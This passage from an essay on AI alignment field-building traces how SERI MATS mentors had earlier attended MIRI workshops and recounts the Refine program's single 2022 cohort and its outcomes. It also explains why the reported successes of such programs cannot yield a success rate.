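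### Participants who became mentors

At least nine of the seventeen mentors in *SERI MATS Program* had attended a MIRI workshop or MSFP. Eight appear on MIRI's workshop lists, and Wentworth was at the 2019 writing day. The table gives one event for each, though some attended several.

| SERI MATS mentor, winter 2022–23 | MIRI event | Affiliation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch | Workshop, July 2013 | UC Berkeley |
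| Stuart Armstrong | Workshop, November 2013 | Oxford |
| Nate Soares | Workshop, December 2013 | Google |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Introductory workshop, May 2015 | Metaqube |
| Victoria Krakovna | Introductory workshop, June 2015 | Harvard |
| Owain Evans | Introductory workshop, August 2015 | MIT |
| Evan Hubinger | Interns' workshop, July 2018 | MIRI |
| Alexander Turner | Interns' workshop, July 2018 | UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI |
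| John Wentworth | MSFP writing day, August 2019 | – |

Hubinger was at the 2019 writing day too. So was Kokotajlo, who isn't on the winter list but mentored at AISC6 in early 2022.

This overlap mostly shows that MIRI's events attracted people who were already entering the field. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, the year before her workshop. By the 2019 writing day, Hubinger had interned at MIRI and published *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Kokotajlo wrote in his post that he had come across one of that paper's main concepts a few years earlier. The field was also so small that almost anyone seriously interested in it was likely to attend a MIRI event eventually.

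The camps had the same problem. Adam Shimi worked at AISC4 on what it means for a system to pursue a goal and published a long series of posts about it. Remmelt Ellen thought Shimi would probably have written about as much without the camp, because he was already focused on the subject.

Attracting such people still has some value. The events gave them deadlines, collaborators and critics, and Garrabrant's account shows that these could change the course of a project. The histories can't show whether the programs turned anyone into a researcher who would otherwise have done something else. Comparing accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed a place would be better evidence, but neither MIRI nor CFAR seems to have published such a comparison.

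### Refine

In 2022 Shimi tried to produce original researchers. He thought newcomers absorb a mentor's view of the problem along with the mentor's knowledge, which makes it harder for them to explore a very different approach. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes SERI MATS and AISC6 as an "accelerated PhD model" with this drawback, and says the earlier camps lacked detailed feedback.

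Refine therefore had one generalist mentor, Shimi himself, who would question any approach without recruiting participants for his own. The program began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers come to know anything about alignment. For the next ten weeks, participants developed ideas and discussed their assumptions and weaknesses with Shimi. They continued with an idea if it seemed worth pursuing, and otherwise wrote it up and started on another. A LessWrong page on *Refine* shows that the program also held days for publishing blog posts, much as MSFP had done.

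The first cohort ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. Its members were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. One was relatively new to alignment, two already knew the field well, and two had thought about it a lot on their own.

The program's aim was to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, comparable to Wentworth, Christiano or Kosoy. By that standard, Shimi scored it zero out of five. Two participants had research bets close to established approaches, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training. Conjecture also reports that the participants published about 25 posts, and that all five said the program was more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

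Shimi blamed himself for much of the result. He had advertised mainly in effective altruism and rationalist circles, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant also needed to improve in at least one of the traits he thought necessary, such as generating ideas or coping with independent work. He wished he had begun with exercises in finding holes in theories of alignment and a broad tour of existing research. That wish is in tension with his original diagnosis, since he now thought participants needed more exposure to established work before they could be original. One way to reconcile the two is to teach many agendas at once, so that no single one dominates.

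He decided not to run another cohort. He had come to think that creating new researchers left the hardest question, what solving alignment requires, for other people to answer later. He preferred to work on it himself, and he thought SERI MATS was doing well at bringing people into the field.

The count of zero was honest, but it was taken very early, a few weeks after Refine ended. Garrabrant would also have scored zero four months after starting his MIRIx group, because he had abandoned his only proposal by then. In 2023 Leake founded Orthogonal, a group with its own theoretical agenda, and Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training. Refine may have had little to do with either group, but both were founded too late to be counted.

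### Why the successes give no success rate

Refine is the only one of these cases where the organizer reported every participant's outcome. Even there, if each participant had a one-in-five chance of developing a radically new agenda, a cohort of five would still produce none about a third of the time.

For the other programs, the results described here are ones that people remembered, cited or listed. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts, including projects that failed and left no paper. Some successful work is also missing, such as Jay Bailey's unpublished experiment on deception by GPT-3.

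A complete count of conference papers wouldn't settle the matter either. Of the about 36 teams at the first five camps, two are known to have reached the main program of a leading machine learning conference, while none of AISC6's 13 teams is known to have done so. But if AISC6's teams had the same chance as the earlier ones, the probability of no such paper from 13 teams would still be 48 percent. Conference papers are also a poor measure of alignment research. Counting them would leave out Kokotajlo's post on commitment races, which reached its readers without one.
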